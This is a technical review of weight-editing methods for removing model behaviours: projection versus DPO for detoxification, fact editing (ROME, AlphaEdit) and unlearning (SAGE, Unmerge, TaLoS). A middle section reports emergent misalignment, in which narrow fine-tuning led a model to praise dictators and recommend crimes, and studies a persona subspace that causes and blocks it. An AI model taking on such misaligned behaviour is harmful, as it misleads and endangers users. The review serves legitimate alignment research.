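Reversed labels barely affect ProFS because it finds its directions from TᵀT, and reversing a label only flips the sign of a row of T, which leaves TᵀT unchanged. Only μ, the average of the texts labeled non-toxic, depends on the labels, and its direction changes little because the averages for toxic and non-toxic text are nearly parallel. DPO depends on the signs, so wrong pairs cancel some of the correct ones. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the average signal is 1 − 2p times the original, which is zero when half the labels are wrong.

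ProFS also worked for a broader set of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. When ProFS edited Mistral 7B using 500 preference pairs, a language model judge rated the edited model's answers above the original's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for DPO.

### Projection and the first DPO step

Uppaal and colleagues describe ProFS as a denoised version of a single DPO step. They argue this using a simplified model in which the probability of the next token y is proportional to exp(w_yᵀWx), where x is the model's current state, W is a weight matrix and w_y is the output vector for token y.

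Consider a pair of texts at the first token where they differ. Both have the same state x at that point, so the normalizing terms in the two probabilities cancel. The model also still equals its frozen copy, so the first gradient step changes W by

ΔW = c (w_clean − w_toxic) xᵀ

where c is a positive constant. Uppaal and colleagues use a more general formula, with a different state for each text:

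ΔW = c (w_clean x_cleanᵀ − w_toxic x_toxicᵀ)

Under the paper's model of the embeddings, the DPO step contains the toxic directions B, mixed with the average embedding, the context and noise. DPO reduces the noise by averaging over many pairs, whereas singular value decomposition extracts the main directions from a few pairs. However, the general formula for the step omits the normalizing terms, which don't cancel exactly when the states differ.

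The version with a shared state shows more clearly what a DPO step and a projection have in common. Let d be the unit vector pointing from w_clean to w_toxic, and suppose that the projection removes this same direction. For a new input z, the two edits change what W writes along d as follows:

| Edit | Change to W | Change in output along d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO step | −c′ d xᵀ | −c′ (x·z) |
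| Projection | −d dᵀW | −dᵀWz |

Here c′ is another positive constant. The DPO step moves the output away from toxicity for every input that resembles x. The projection sets the output's component along d to zero, whatever its value was. If that component is −3 for an input resembling x, the projection raises it to 0, while the DPO step lowers it further. Both edits change the output along d, but they can differ in sign and size, so a projection is a DPO step only in a limited sense.

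Uppaal and colleagues also compared the two edits in GPT-2 medium by measuring how much of the first DPO gradient G lies in the toxic subspace. They used the ratio ‖PG‖/‖G‖, where P projects onto that subspace. The ratio was much higher than for a random matrix, especially in later layers and with more pairs. This is good evidence that both edits involve the same directions. But the ratio is the same for G and −G, so it isn't evidence that they move the weights the same way. The paper's appendix labels the toxic text as preferred. A DPO step with those labels would make the model more toxic, but the ratio would be the same.

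The edits' effects on the output are better evidence that the two are similar. Both lowered the probability of toxic tokens and raised that of common ones, and for both, the effects of editing separate layers were roughly additive.

*MetaSteer* (2026) approximates DPO's effect on the final hidden state as a fixed offset, similar to the one Lee and colleagues found. The single-token calculation gives a direction that depends on which two tokens are compared, so it doesn't by itself imply that all examples share one direction.

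### Larger models and different measures

Duan and colleagues tested DPO and projection on models with up to 14 billion parameters. They found that in Qwen3-0.6B, the directions ProFS extracts from some layers are mostly unrelated to toxicity. Their method, GLOSS, pools candidate directions from all layers and keeps those most strongly associated with a list of offensive words. It combines these into one subspace and projects it out of the MLPs' writing matrices. The last column below shows a control that removes a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

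| Model | No edit | DPO | ProFS | GLOSS | Random subspace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 | 0.275 | 0.296 | 0.245 | 0.413 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.392 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 0.462 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 | 0.291 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.292 | 0.227 | 0.214 | 0.473 |

Removing a random subspace hardly changed toxicity, even though it raised perplexity more than GLOSS did in all four models. This control is strong evidence that GLOSS's effect on toxicity depends on which directions it removes. GLOSS also reduced toxicity more than DPO in every model, but left perplexity somewhat higher than DPO did.

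These results don't show that projection beats fully trained DPO. Duan and colleagues trained DPO on 2,000 pairs, and so did Uppaal and colleagues in their main comparison, while Lee and colleagues needed about 6,000 pairs for training to converge.

Comparing scores across the studies is difficult. Lee and colleagues scored toxicity with Perspective API, and the other teams used a classifier called Detoxify. Even with the same classifier and prompts, unedited GPT-2 medium scored 0.480 in Uppaal's study and 0.545 in Yang's, perhaps because the teams generated or scored the text differently. Percentage reductions allow a rough comparison for this model:

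| Study | Edit | Reduction in toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues | DPO, about 6,000 pairs | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues | DPO, up to 24,576 pairs | 61% |
| Uppaal and colleagues | DPO, 2,000 pairs | 24% |
| Uppaal and colleagues | ProFS, 500 pairs | 44% |

With enough data, DPO therefore probably reduces toxicity more than ProFS does in GPT-2 medium. It may also reduce toxicity more than GLOSS does in Llama 3.1 8B, where DPO achieved a 51% reduction in Yang's study and GLOSS achieved 43% in Duan's. But Yang's DPO training roughly doubled that model's perplexity, from about 7 to 15, while GLOSS raised it only from 9.7 to 11.2.

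Together, the studies support projection when an editor has only a few hundred pairs or unreliable labels, and DPO when reliable pairs are plentiful and some loss of fluency is acceptable. They don't support deleting individual toxic neurons, which had little effect in the models tested.

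## Why deleting a relevant direction can leave the behavior in place

Deleting toxic neurons may have had little effect partly because of the signs of their activations, but deletion can also fail for more general reasons. Other weights may produce the same behavior, or the edit may delete something other than the intended target. Later layers may also read the behavior from one direction while the weight changes that produce it lie along others.

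### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behavior if the behavior weakens without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behavior when the other components under study are missing. Deleting a component tests only whether it is necessary. If either of two components can produce a behavior alone, both are sufficient and neither is necessary, so deleting just one leaves the behavior in place.

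Liao and colleagues tested both properties for groups of fine-tuning updates in CLIP. They tested necessity by reverting one group. They tested sufficiency by retention, which keeps one group and reverts all the others. With A for accuracy, the two measures are

cost of reversion = A(fine-tuned) − A(group reverted)

recovery = [A(only this group retained) − A(base)] / [A(fine-tuned) − A(base)]

Both tests keep the pretrained weights in place, so a recovery of 1 means that a group of updates is sufficient when added to the base model.

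Fine-tuning on financial charts raised accuracy from 13.6% to 98.5%. Reverting the updates to the attention heads' value and output matrices, which determine what a head copies between positions, did not reduce accuracy. But a model with only those updates reached 82.2%, recovering 81% of the gain. Someone who tested only the reversion might have concluded that the updates had no effect.

The next table compares these value-output (VO) updates with the MLP updates. The last row repeats the flower task with a smaller model.

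| Task | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning | Cost of reverting VO | Recovery from VO alone | Cost of reverting MLPs | Recovery from MLPs alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charts | 13.6%, 98.5% | 0.0 points | 81% | 1.4 points | 99% |
| Flowers | 78.7%, 99.0% | 1.5 points | 55% | 5.0 points | 86% |
| Satellite images | 47.0%, 97.7% | 1.0 points | 87% | 2.4 points | 96% |
| Aircraft | 31.1%, 74.3% | 6.1 points | 43% | 12.7 points | 68% |
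| Flowers, smaller model | 69.7%, 97.4% | 3.0 points | 44% | 12.4 points | 81% |

The VO updates recovered between 43% and 87% of the gain, while Liao and colleagues had predicted at most 25%. The contrast is much weaker for aircraft, where the VO updates were partly necessary and only partly sufficient.

### When other weights do the same job

Reverting both groups at once lowers accuracy far more than reverting each one separately. On charts, the separate reversions lower accuracy by 0 and 1.4 points. But a model that kept only the query and key updates recovered just 34% of the gain, which puts its accuracy at about 42%, a loss of 56 points.

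A behavior can survive the deletion of a relevant direction even if the model has no second copy of the same mechanism. A classifier's margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive margin means the answer is right. Suppose an image has a margin of −3 in the base model, the VO updates add 4 and the MLP updates add 7. Either group alone makes the margin positive, so neither is necessary for a correct answer. Reverting the VO updates lowers the margin from 8 to 4, but the answer stays correct.

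Reverting the VO updates on charts lowered the average margin from 7.6 to 6.1 but left accuracy unchanged. Across the five tasks, the accuracy recoveries of the VO, MLP and query-key updates add up to 130% to 218%, while their margin recoveries add up to 84% to 112%. The three groups therefore seem to contribute roughly additively to the margin, and much of the redundancy comes from having more margin than a correct answer needs. Similarly, the number of toxic or refused responses could stay the same even when the underlying behavior has weakened.

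Liao and colleagues also tested whether any set with the same number of updates would work as well. The VO matrices contain a sixth of the weights in each layer's attention and MLP matrices, so the control kept a random sixth of the changes. The VO updates recovered 48% to 82% of the improvement in loss, while the random sets averaged 26% to 61%. In every task, the VO updates beat all ten random sets. The choice of weights mattered, but the control matched only the number of changes, not their total size, so larger changes may explain some of the VO advantage.

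The random sets did surprisingly well, even though a random sixth of the changes moves the model only about a sixth of the way along the full update. Much of the improvement evidently comes early in that movement, which is another reason why reverting part of an update may have little effect.

Redundancy can also make two standard tests, activation patching and ablation, give different results. Activation patching copies a component's output from a run on one prompt into a run on another and checks whether the answer changes. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that patching measures the difference between a component's outputs on the two prompts, while ablation measures its whole output on one of them.

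Suppose a model's answer depends on the sign of a score, and two components each add 2 to the score on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B, for totals of 4 and −1. Copying (patching) either component's output from A to B raises B's score to 1.5 and flips the answer. Deleting either component instead leaves the scores at 2 and −0.5, so neither answer changes. An editor who chose a component because patching it flipped the answer would therefore overestimate the effect of deleting it.

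Some networks also compensate for deletions. Khemais cites earlier work in which ablating an attention layer caused later layers to change their outputs in ways that partly offset the damage. But deletion fails in the example above without any compensation, so a failed deletion isn't evidence that the network compensated.

### When the edit deletes something else

Liao and colleagues also projected out individual directions. They took the two main output directions of each attention head's delta and selected those that matched phrases about financial charts. In the chart model, 41 of 96 heads had at least one match. When they trained on the same images with generic text labels, no head had a match, so the directions reflected what the fine-tuning taught.

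Projecting 56 of these directions out of the 41 heads lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, while random projections barely lowered it. But removing a concept's directions did not mainly hurt that concept for any of the six concepts that could be tested.

The likely reason is that the projection deleted the wrong content. The fine-tuned heads contained 28.4 times as much along these directions as the delta did. Reverting every VO update, including everything the delta had added along these directions, did not reduce accuracy, so the 2.9-point loss probably came from deleting pretrained weights.

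To undo only what fine-tuning added along d, an editor can use

W′ = W − d dᵀΔW

where ΔW is the matrix's delta. This is reversion restricted to one direction. With a ratio of 28.4, it subtracts about 3.5% as much as the projection W − d dᵀW does.

The projections had larger effects in models that kept only the VO updates, which had no MLP updates to make up for the loss. In these models, the projections lowered recovery by 37 percentage points more than random projections did on charts, 74 points more on satellite images and 8 to 18 points more on the other tasks. The directions evidently mattered in these models, but the edits again deleted pretrained content, so the results don't show how much the updates along those directions contributed.

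An edit can also miss its target because the chosen component doesn't do one specific job. In a small model, Vigouroux and Sharkey found components whose deletion suppressed the "np" and "pd" completions with little other damage. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tested the selectivity of deletion in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their method, ASPD, splits a matrix into rank-one components and pairs each with an activation feature, so that a component counts as active only when its feature is present.

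In one experiment, researchers picked features in a matrix's output and deleted the components that seemed to affect those features most. They divided the change in the chosen features by the change in all the others, then compared this score with that from deleting the same number of random components. In an attention output matrix of Qwen3-8B, ASPD scored 6.7 times as high as random deletion for single features and 11.1 times as high for sets of features. VPD, the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, did no better than random deletion, scoring 0.9 times as high for single features and 0.8 times as high for sets.

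We can't infer much from the VPD result about the small model VPD was designed for, because VPD didn't find meaningful components in Qwen3-8B. When a language model had to pick the odd one out of five text examples, it succeeded 22% of the time with VPD's components and 57% of the time with ASPD's. Guessing would give 20%.

Even ASPD's deletions were imprecise. Its raw score for single features in Qwen3-8B was 0.053, so the chosen features changed only about 5% as much as the others. Its advantage over random deletion was also smaller in other models, at 3.1 times for GPT-2 small and 2.7 times for Gemma 2 2B.

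### Reading a behavior and writing it

Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that narrow harmful fine-tuning can cause, provides the clearest evidence that reading and writing can differ. As Nadaf recounts, researchers discovered it by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't have caused it.

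Nadaf looked for a cause in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before the model had any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious, so differences in the activations reflected the description of the speaker. The main directions of these differences form a persona subspace, with at most four directions at each of three middle layers. Versions of the subspace from four unrelated domains overlapped 657 times as much as random subspaces would.

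Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice and intervened in several ways. A language model judged the answers to questions on other topics.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Without the intervention | Random subspace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project out of activations during training | 0.0% | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Project out of weight gradients during training | 26.6% | 26.7% | not tested |
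| Keep only the part of the gradients in the subspace | 11.5% | 26.7% | not tested |
| Project out of activations after training | 17.7% | 27.9% | 28.2% |

Projecting the subspace out of the activations during training prevented misalignment completely. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the difference in behavior came from the trained weights. Applying the same projection to the gradients of the matrices that write to the residual stream had no effect on misalignment, even though it stopped those matrices from learning to write along the subspace.

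A short calculation suggests why. Let d be the direction from which later layers read the persona, and suppose an earlier matrix changes its output by a small vector δ. By the time the stream reaches the later layers, the layers in between have turned δ into approximately Jδ, where J is a matrix of derivatives. The component along d therefore changes by

dᵀJδ = (Jᵀd)ᵀδ

For the earlier matrix, the most effective direction is Jᵀd, which may differ from d. Suppose d = (1, 0) and Jᵀd = (1, 0.8). If the editor forbids changes along d, training can still move the output along (0, 1), and each unit moved adds 0.8 to the component that later layers read. Projecting d out of the activations where later layers read them blocks the persona, regardless of which weights produced it.

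However, the runs with activation projections trained seven kinds of matrices, while the runs with gradient projections trained only two. Nadaf therefore compares each projection only with its own control.

The persona subspace was also sufficient to produce misalignment. Adding increasing amounts of its main direction to the original model's activations raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4%, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. The subspace was necessary for misalignment to develop in these training runs, but projecting it out of a model that was already misaligned removed only about 36% of the misalignment.

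The projection prevented misalignment but also eliminated the risky advice the model had been trained to give, which fell from 90.2% of answers to zero. Nadaf says the projection may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character, but didn't test this. The measurement isn't independent of the main result, because both use the judge's alignment scores. The random subspace used as a control had as many directions as the persona subspace but probably contained much less of the model's activity, so the comparison doesn't show that the persona directions were special. According to Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt also reduced misalignment with this kind of projection, at two other model sizes.

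### Three weight edits that failed

Nadaf also tried three ways of removing the persona from finished weights. The tests measured what Nadaf calls the margin, which is how much more probable misaligned answers were than aligned ones under the model.

Nadaf tried to remove a model's misalignment without removing its ability to portray villains. Nadaf found directions for both, removed the part of the misalignment direction that overlapped with the villain directions, and projected the rest out of the original model's writing matrices. The misalignment margin fell by 0.23, but the margin for portraying bad characters fell by 0.46. The difference between the two drops wasn't statistically significant, but the edit didn't selectively target misalignment.

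A second edit subtracted the persona component from the fine-tuning updates of three misaligned models, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Misalignment fell no more than performance on the narrow tasks did. The component was only 0.3% of each update, so there was little to subtract. The persona subspace spans up to 12 directions in a space of 5,120, and a random set of 12 directions would contain about 0.23% of an update's squared length. If the 0.3% is also a share of squared length, the persona subspace contained hardly more of each update than chance would predict.

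For the third edit, Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of the original model's writing matrices at the three middle layers, then added the persona direction to the activations to measure how large an addition would bring the behavior back. The smallest effective addition was 0.15 times the typical length of the residual stream, both before and after the edit. About 97% of the persona directions extracted from the edited model lay inside the subspace the edit was meant to clear.

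Neither result is surprising. The edit changed six matrices, and the model's other 45 layers could still write along the persona directions. The injected vector bypassed the edited matrices, and the layers that read it were unchanged. The test is good evidence that the edit left the reading mechanism intact, but a weight edit could stop the model from producing the persona on its own and still fail this test. Nadaf tried doses in steps of 0.075, so the test could also have missed a small change.

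These three failures are not fully independent evidence, because all the edits treated activation directions as if they were the right output directions for the weights, and none used Jᵀd. Nadaf also didn't generate and judge answers from the edited models. The results cover one model and one way of turning activation directions into weight edits, so they don't rule out removing emergent misalignment by editing weights.

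Nadaf found better candidates for the writing directions in the updates of the three misaligned models. In a new fine-tuning run, eight directions shared by those updates contained 17.1% of the squared size of the LoRA output factors on the writing matrices, compared with the 0.16% expected by chance. Preventing training from writing along them lowered the misalignment margin by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for eight random directions. But the share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the margin for portraying bad characters dropped from 9.31 to 3.50. Nadaf did not test deleting these directions after training or measure how much they overlap with the persona subspace.

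### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Work on factual knowledge had already cast doubt on the assumption that an editor should find where a behavior is stored and edit that place. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

The researchers located facts by causal tracing. For example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the completion of "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowered this to 0.001. The researchers then restored the original activations in a few layers at a time. The more the probability recovered, the more information about the fact they took those layers to contain.

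*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested whether edits work best where causal tracing locates a fact. It mainly used ROME, which makes a rank-one signed update to one MLP's output matrix so that the model gives a new answer. Edits were not generally more successful where tracing effects were stronger. The correlation between the two was close to zero in most layers and −0.13 in layer 6, ROME's usual choice. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

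ROME's average success was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found a similarly weak relationship with other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing explained at most 3.2% of the variance in success beyond what the choice of layer explained.

The study suggests that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers contribute. This makes sense for a signed update, which can work anywhere it can change the answer, but a deletion can remove only what is already there. The study's erasure edits were also signed updates, which trained the weights to make the true answer less likely, so the study doesn't show that location is irrelevant to deletion.

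Later work found cases where the location of an edit matters. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes editing the MLP layers where a model looks up a fact, rather than the later components that extract it for the answer, because another component may still be able to extract a fact that remains in the residual stream. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) studied a model with separate memory sites. A single site had 93% to 98% of the weight when the model recalled a fact, and editing the wrong site left recall intact.

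Whether deleting a direction removes a behavior may also depend on the kind of behavior. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that studies of unlearning and fact editing report large advantages for targeting specific components over random ones, which contradicts its own results for post-training in general. It suggests this is because factual knowledge depends mainly on MLPs, and the MLPs that matter for a task tend to stay the same during training.

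Researchers usually can't check whether they have found the right weights, because nobody knows where a model stores a fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, solved this by choosing the location in advance. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, divided the people into groups, and let training on each group's details change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then tried to remove some of the details with three existing unlearning methods.

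The researchers measured precision as the probability that a method's changes singled out a weight storing the unwanted details over one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method, SimNPO, scored 0.515. It still suppressed the addresses almost as well as a comparison method that edited only the weights that stored them. This agrees with Hase's finding that an edit can work even when it changes weights that don't store the information.

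The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models on other people's details and tried to extract the deleted addresses again. Models edited with the comparison method leaked the fewest addresses, although the method simply raised the loss on the unwanted details and lowered it on the details to keep. Editing the right weights therefore seems to matter more for preventing a fact from returning than for suppressing it at first. However, SimNPO resisted the same attack equally well for phone and driver's license numbers. These models were also designed to store the details in a fixed set of weights, while ordinary training may spread a fact much more widely.

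## Using projection to confine a signed update

An editor who doesn't know where a model stores a behavior may still know which other behaviors an edit has to leave alone. Projecting a signed update before adding it can help protect those behaviors. This only limits what the update can change, whereas projecting the weights deletes something the model already does. The editor still chooses the update's sign and size.

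### Projecting the update instead of the weights

Let ΔW be a signed update to a matrix W, d a unit vector in W's output space, and u a unit vector in W's input space.

| Edit | New matrix | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project the weights | W − d dᵀW | W writes nothing along d |
| Project the update's outputs | W + (I − d dᵀ)ΔW | W writes along d exactly as before |
| Project the update's inputs | W + ΔW(I − u uᵀ) | an input along u gives the same output as before |

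In the earlier sentiment example, W wrote (2, 3) along d per unit of each input. Suppose an update would add (−1, 4). Projecting d out of the weights leaves (0, 0) along d, while projecting it out of the update leaves the original (2, 3). A badly chosen direction usually does less harm in the second case, because the projection can delete only part of the update and doesn't change the original weights.

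The restricted reversion in the previous section, W − d dᵀΔW, is the same as projecting d out of the update's outputs. In that formula W is the fine-tuned matrix, so undoing the update along d leaves the base matrix plus the projected update.

Restricting an update's output directions can be weak protection, because later layers may turn other directions into the same behavior. This probably happened with Nadaf's gradient projections. Restricting its input directions is stronger protection, because if every edited matrix gives the same output as before for some text, so does the whole model.

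### AlphaEdit

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restrict inputs in order to rewrite facts. Their method edits the output matrix W of an MLP. A subject and relation, such as "The latest Olympic Game" and "was held in", produce an input vector called a key, and W turns the key into a value that encodes the answer, "Paris". The method has four steps:

1. Collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, as a sample of what the model should keep, and put them side by side in a matrix K₀.
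2. Find the input directions that these keys hardly use, which are the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues below 0.01. With these eigenvectors as the columns of Û, the matrix P = ÛÛᵀ projects onto the space they span, called the null space.
3. Among updates of the form ΔP, find the one that comes closest to giving the new facts' keys their new values. Penalties discourage large updates and changes to facts edited earlier.
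4. Add this update to W.

The preserved keys have almost no component in the null space, so PK₀ ≈ 0 and

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ ≈ WK₀

The two sides would be exactly equal if the eigenvalues were zero.

For example, let W have rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). The key to preserve is k₀ = (1, 1), which gives the output (3, 4). The fact to rewrite has the key k₁ = (1, 0) and the output (2, 1), which should become (4, 1). The only input direction perpendicular to k₀ is (1, −1)/√2, so P has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). In the table, the second row of every update is (0, 0).

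| Update | Its first row | Output for k₁ | Output for k₀ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 4) |
| Smallest update that rewrites the fact | (2, 0) | (4, 1) | (5, 4) |
| The same update, projected | (1, −1) | (3, 1) | (3, 4) |
| Best update within the null space | (2, −2) | (4, 1) | (3, 4) |

Projecting the finished update leaves the output for k₀ unchanged but moves the edited output only halfway to the new answer. AlphaEdit avoids this by restricting the search to the null space from the start, though its penalty on the update's size can still leave the edited output short of the target.

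The last update is 1.4 times as long as the smallest one, and it would have to be much longer if the keys were more alike. If k₁ were (1, 0.9), changing its output by the same amount would take a first row of (20, −20). The output for k₀ would still be (3, 4), but a similar key that wasn't in the sample, such as (1, 1.05), would have its first output lowered by 1. The row (2, −2) lowers it by only 0.1. If k₁ were parallel to k₀, no update could change one output and preserve the other.

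AlphaEdit inserts facts instead of suppressing a behavior, so it is more natural to compare it with an unconfined fact edit such as MEMIT than with negation. MEMIT penalizes changes to the preserved keys' outputs but doesn't forbid them. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after 2,000 edits. Specificity measures how well the edits preserve closely related facts.

| Measure | Unedited | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
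| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers the new answer | 7.9% | 65.7% | 98.9% |
| Prefers it when reworded | 10.6% | 64.7% | 94.2% |
| Specificity | 89.5% | 51.6% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit did better on every measure, but its specificity still fell by more than 20 points. The two-input example suggests a reason, since related facts probably have similar keys and most of them aren't in the sample.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these scores at 2,000 edits and then kept editing. After 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new answer only 48% to 49% of the time, about chance. They suggest that the edits may use up the null space's limited number of dimensions. But GPT-J recovered to 97.8% after 10,000 edits, and they couldn't tell whether the recovery was real. The edited models also wrote incoherent text, possibly because of a fault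 in the published code.

AlphaEdit barely worked on Phi-3, and on Gemma 2 only 45% of the edits succeeded. Suresh and Hariharan point out that Gemma 2 normalizes the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which AlphaEdit doesn't account for. This could explain why edits missed their targets, but not damage to preserved keys, because an unchanged output is still unchanged after normalization.

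### SAGE

AlphaEdit restricts an update while calculating it, whereas *SAGE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cleans up an update that another method has already produced. It takes a model that has gone through unlearning, which is training meant to make it forget certain data, and subtracts the original weights to get an update Δ for each matrix.

They then run 128 examples of data to keep through the model, record the inputs to each matrix, and find the main directions of these inputs. With X as the inputs restricted to these directions, the cleaned update T minimizes

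‖T − Δ‖² + c‖TX‖²

The first term keeps T close to the original update. The second penalizes changes to the matrix's output on data to keep, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies the part of the update that reads a given main direction by

1 / (1 + cσ²)

where σ measures how strongly the retained data uses that direction. With the default c = 5, a direction with σ = 2 keeps about 5% of its update, while one with σ = 0.1 keeps about 95%. A very large c would turn this soft shrinking into a hard projection. Because shrinking can also weaken the forgetting, the last step multiplies the whole update by a coefficient that restores it.

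The main test used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Zhang and colleagues measured extraction strength, which is how much of a text the model can still reproduce, and averaged it over six unlearning methods, three model sizes and three amounts of data to forget. SAGE raised extraction strength from 0.587 to 0.741 on the retained data and lowered it from 0.127 to 0.123 on the data to forget. In a test of removing dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, SAGE raised average general-knowledge accuracy from 49.6% to 52.1% with similar forgetting.

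The final rescaling doesn't explain these gains. In a 1B model trained with the unlearning method WGA, retention was 0.627 without SAGE and 0.629 with SAGE but its penalty switched off. Even a weak penalty of c = 0.01 raised retention to 0.722, and the default raised it to 0.734. With another method, RMU, the same model had little to gain, and its retention went from 0.707 to 0.709.

Cleaning an update can also make it easier for an attacker to tell which data the model was supposed to forget. The average score on a measure of this risk fell from 68 to 64, but the score for one RMU model rose from 46 to 85.

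None of the eleven unlearning methods in the study was plain negation, so the results don't show how much SAGE would improve a negated task vector. An editor could still apply the formula to one.

### Unmerge

*UNMERGE* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) compares its method with plain negation. Negation requires a separate fine-tuning run on the data to forget. Unmerge starts from the task vector τ of a model trained on all the data and searches for a part of it, τ_F, that accounts for the data to forget. The remainder, τ − τ_F, should still work for everything else.

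In each layer, the method finds the main input directions for the data to forget and for the data to keep. If P_F and P_R project onto these two sets of directions, τ_F minimizes

‖(τ − τ_F)P_F‖² + c‖τ_F P_R‖² + γ‖τ_F‖²

The first term makes the remainder respond as little as possible to the data to forget. The second stops τ_F from responding to the data to keep, and the third limits its size. The exact solution takes the part of τ that reads each forget direction and multiplies it by

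1 / (1 + γ + c cos²φ)

where φ is the angle between that direction and the retained directions. With c = 4 and γ = 0, for example, the factor is 1 for a direction that the retained data doesn't use and 0.2 for one that it fully shares.

The editor subtracts ατ_F from the trained model. With α = 1 and no penalties, this is reversion limited to the inputs to forget. The best coefficients were greater than 1, so the edit went past reversion toward negation.

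The tests involved making ResNet-50, an image classifier, forget whole groups of classes. The table shows accuracy for pretrained models on CIFAR-100, averaged over three groups such as trees, and on cats and dogs in Tiny ImageNet. Weight projection, an earlier method, projects the weights themselves away from the forget directions.

| Task | Edit | Classes to forget | Classes to keep | Held-out images |
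| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | Retrain without the classes | 0.0% | 100.0% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain negation | 2.3% | 95.1% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Weight projection | 0.3% | 99.4% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unmerge | 0.1% | 99.8% | 79.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Retrain without the classes | 0.0% | 100.0% | 74.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Plain negation | 0.3% | 89.7% | 62.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Weight projection | 1.9% | 93.3% | 63.9% |
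| Tiny ImageNet | Unmerge | 0.7% | 99.4% | 72.1% |

All three edits made the models forget almost completely, but Unmerge caused much less collateral damage, especially on Tiny ImageNet. Tang, Tan and Khanna removed terms from the objective and found that nearly all of its advantage over a plain projection came from the second term, the penalty on shared directions.

Unmerge did worse on models trained from scratch. It sets the starting weights to zero for these models, so τ is the entire weight matrix and the edit is a softened projection of the weights. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy on the classes to keep fell to 83.7%, below the 93.3% for negation. A variant that finds the forget directions by training classifiers to recognize the classes scored 97.9%. The models trained from scratch differ from the pretrained ones in other ways, so projecting whole weights may not be the only reason for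 the drop.

### TaLoS

An editor can also confine an update by choosing which weights it may change. This is a projection because it sets the update's other entries to zero. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning* (Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi, 2025) introduces TaLoS, which trains only the 1% to 10% of weights that affect the model's output least. TaLoS estimates this effect by the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's predictions with respect to each weight.

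To first order, a task vector τ changes the output on another task's input by τ·∇f. This product is small if τ changes only weights whose gradients are close to zero, so the method approximates weight disentanglement without using data from other tasks. Together, many weights with small effects can still change the model enough to learn the new task.

The method assumes that weights with little effect on one task also have little effect on others. To check this, Iurada and colleagues set the 10% least sensitive weights to zero. The models kept their accuracy on all the tasks, whichever task's data they used to choose the weights.

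They then subtracted the task vectors, using the coefficient that most lowered accuracy on the target task while keeping at least 95% of the accuracy on a control task. The table includes the linearized training of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, which fine-tunes the model in the tangent space.

| Model | Accuracy on | Unedited | Plain negation | Tangent space | TaLoS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
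| CLIP, largest | target tasks | 65.5% | 20.6% | 10.9% | 10.7% |
| CLIP, largest | control | 75.5% | 72.7% | 72.4% | 73.6% |
| T5-Large | target tasks | 51.7% | 41.5% | 41.4% | 37.2% |
| T5-Large | control | 45.7% | 45.5% | 45.7% | 45.7% |

In CLIP, TaLoS left half as much accuracy on the target tasks as plain negation did, with slightly less damage to the control task. It reduced target accuracy about as much as tangent-space training did, but each training step took a fifth of the time and the edited model runs as an ordinary network. The gain was much smaller in the language model T5. Choosing weights after training, by keeping only the largest entries of an ordinary task vector as TIES does, didn't help in CLIP and left accuracy on the target tasks at 24.5%.

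### When behaviors share directions

Confinement works only if the wanted and unwanted behaviors differ in the directions or weights they use. If both use exactly the same ones, a projection that protects one behavior also protects the other. Unmerge has this problem with random training images, which have no distinctive directions in common. When it was used to forget a set of such images, it left the model almost unchanged.

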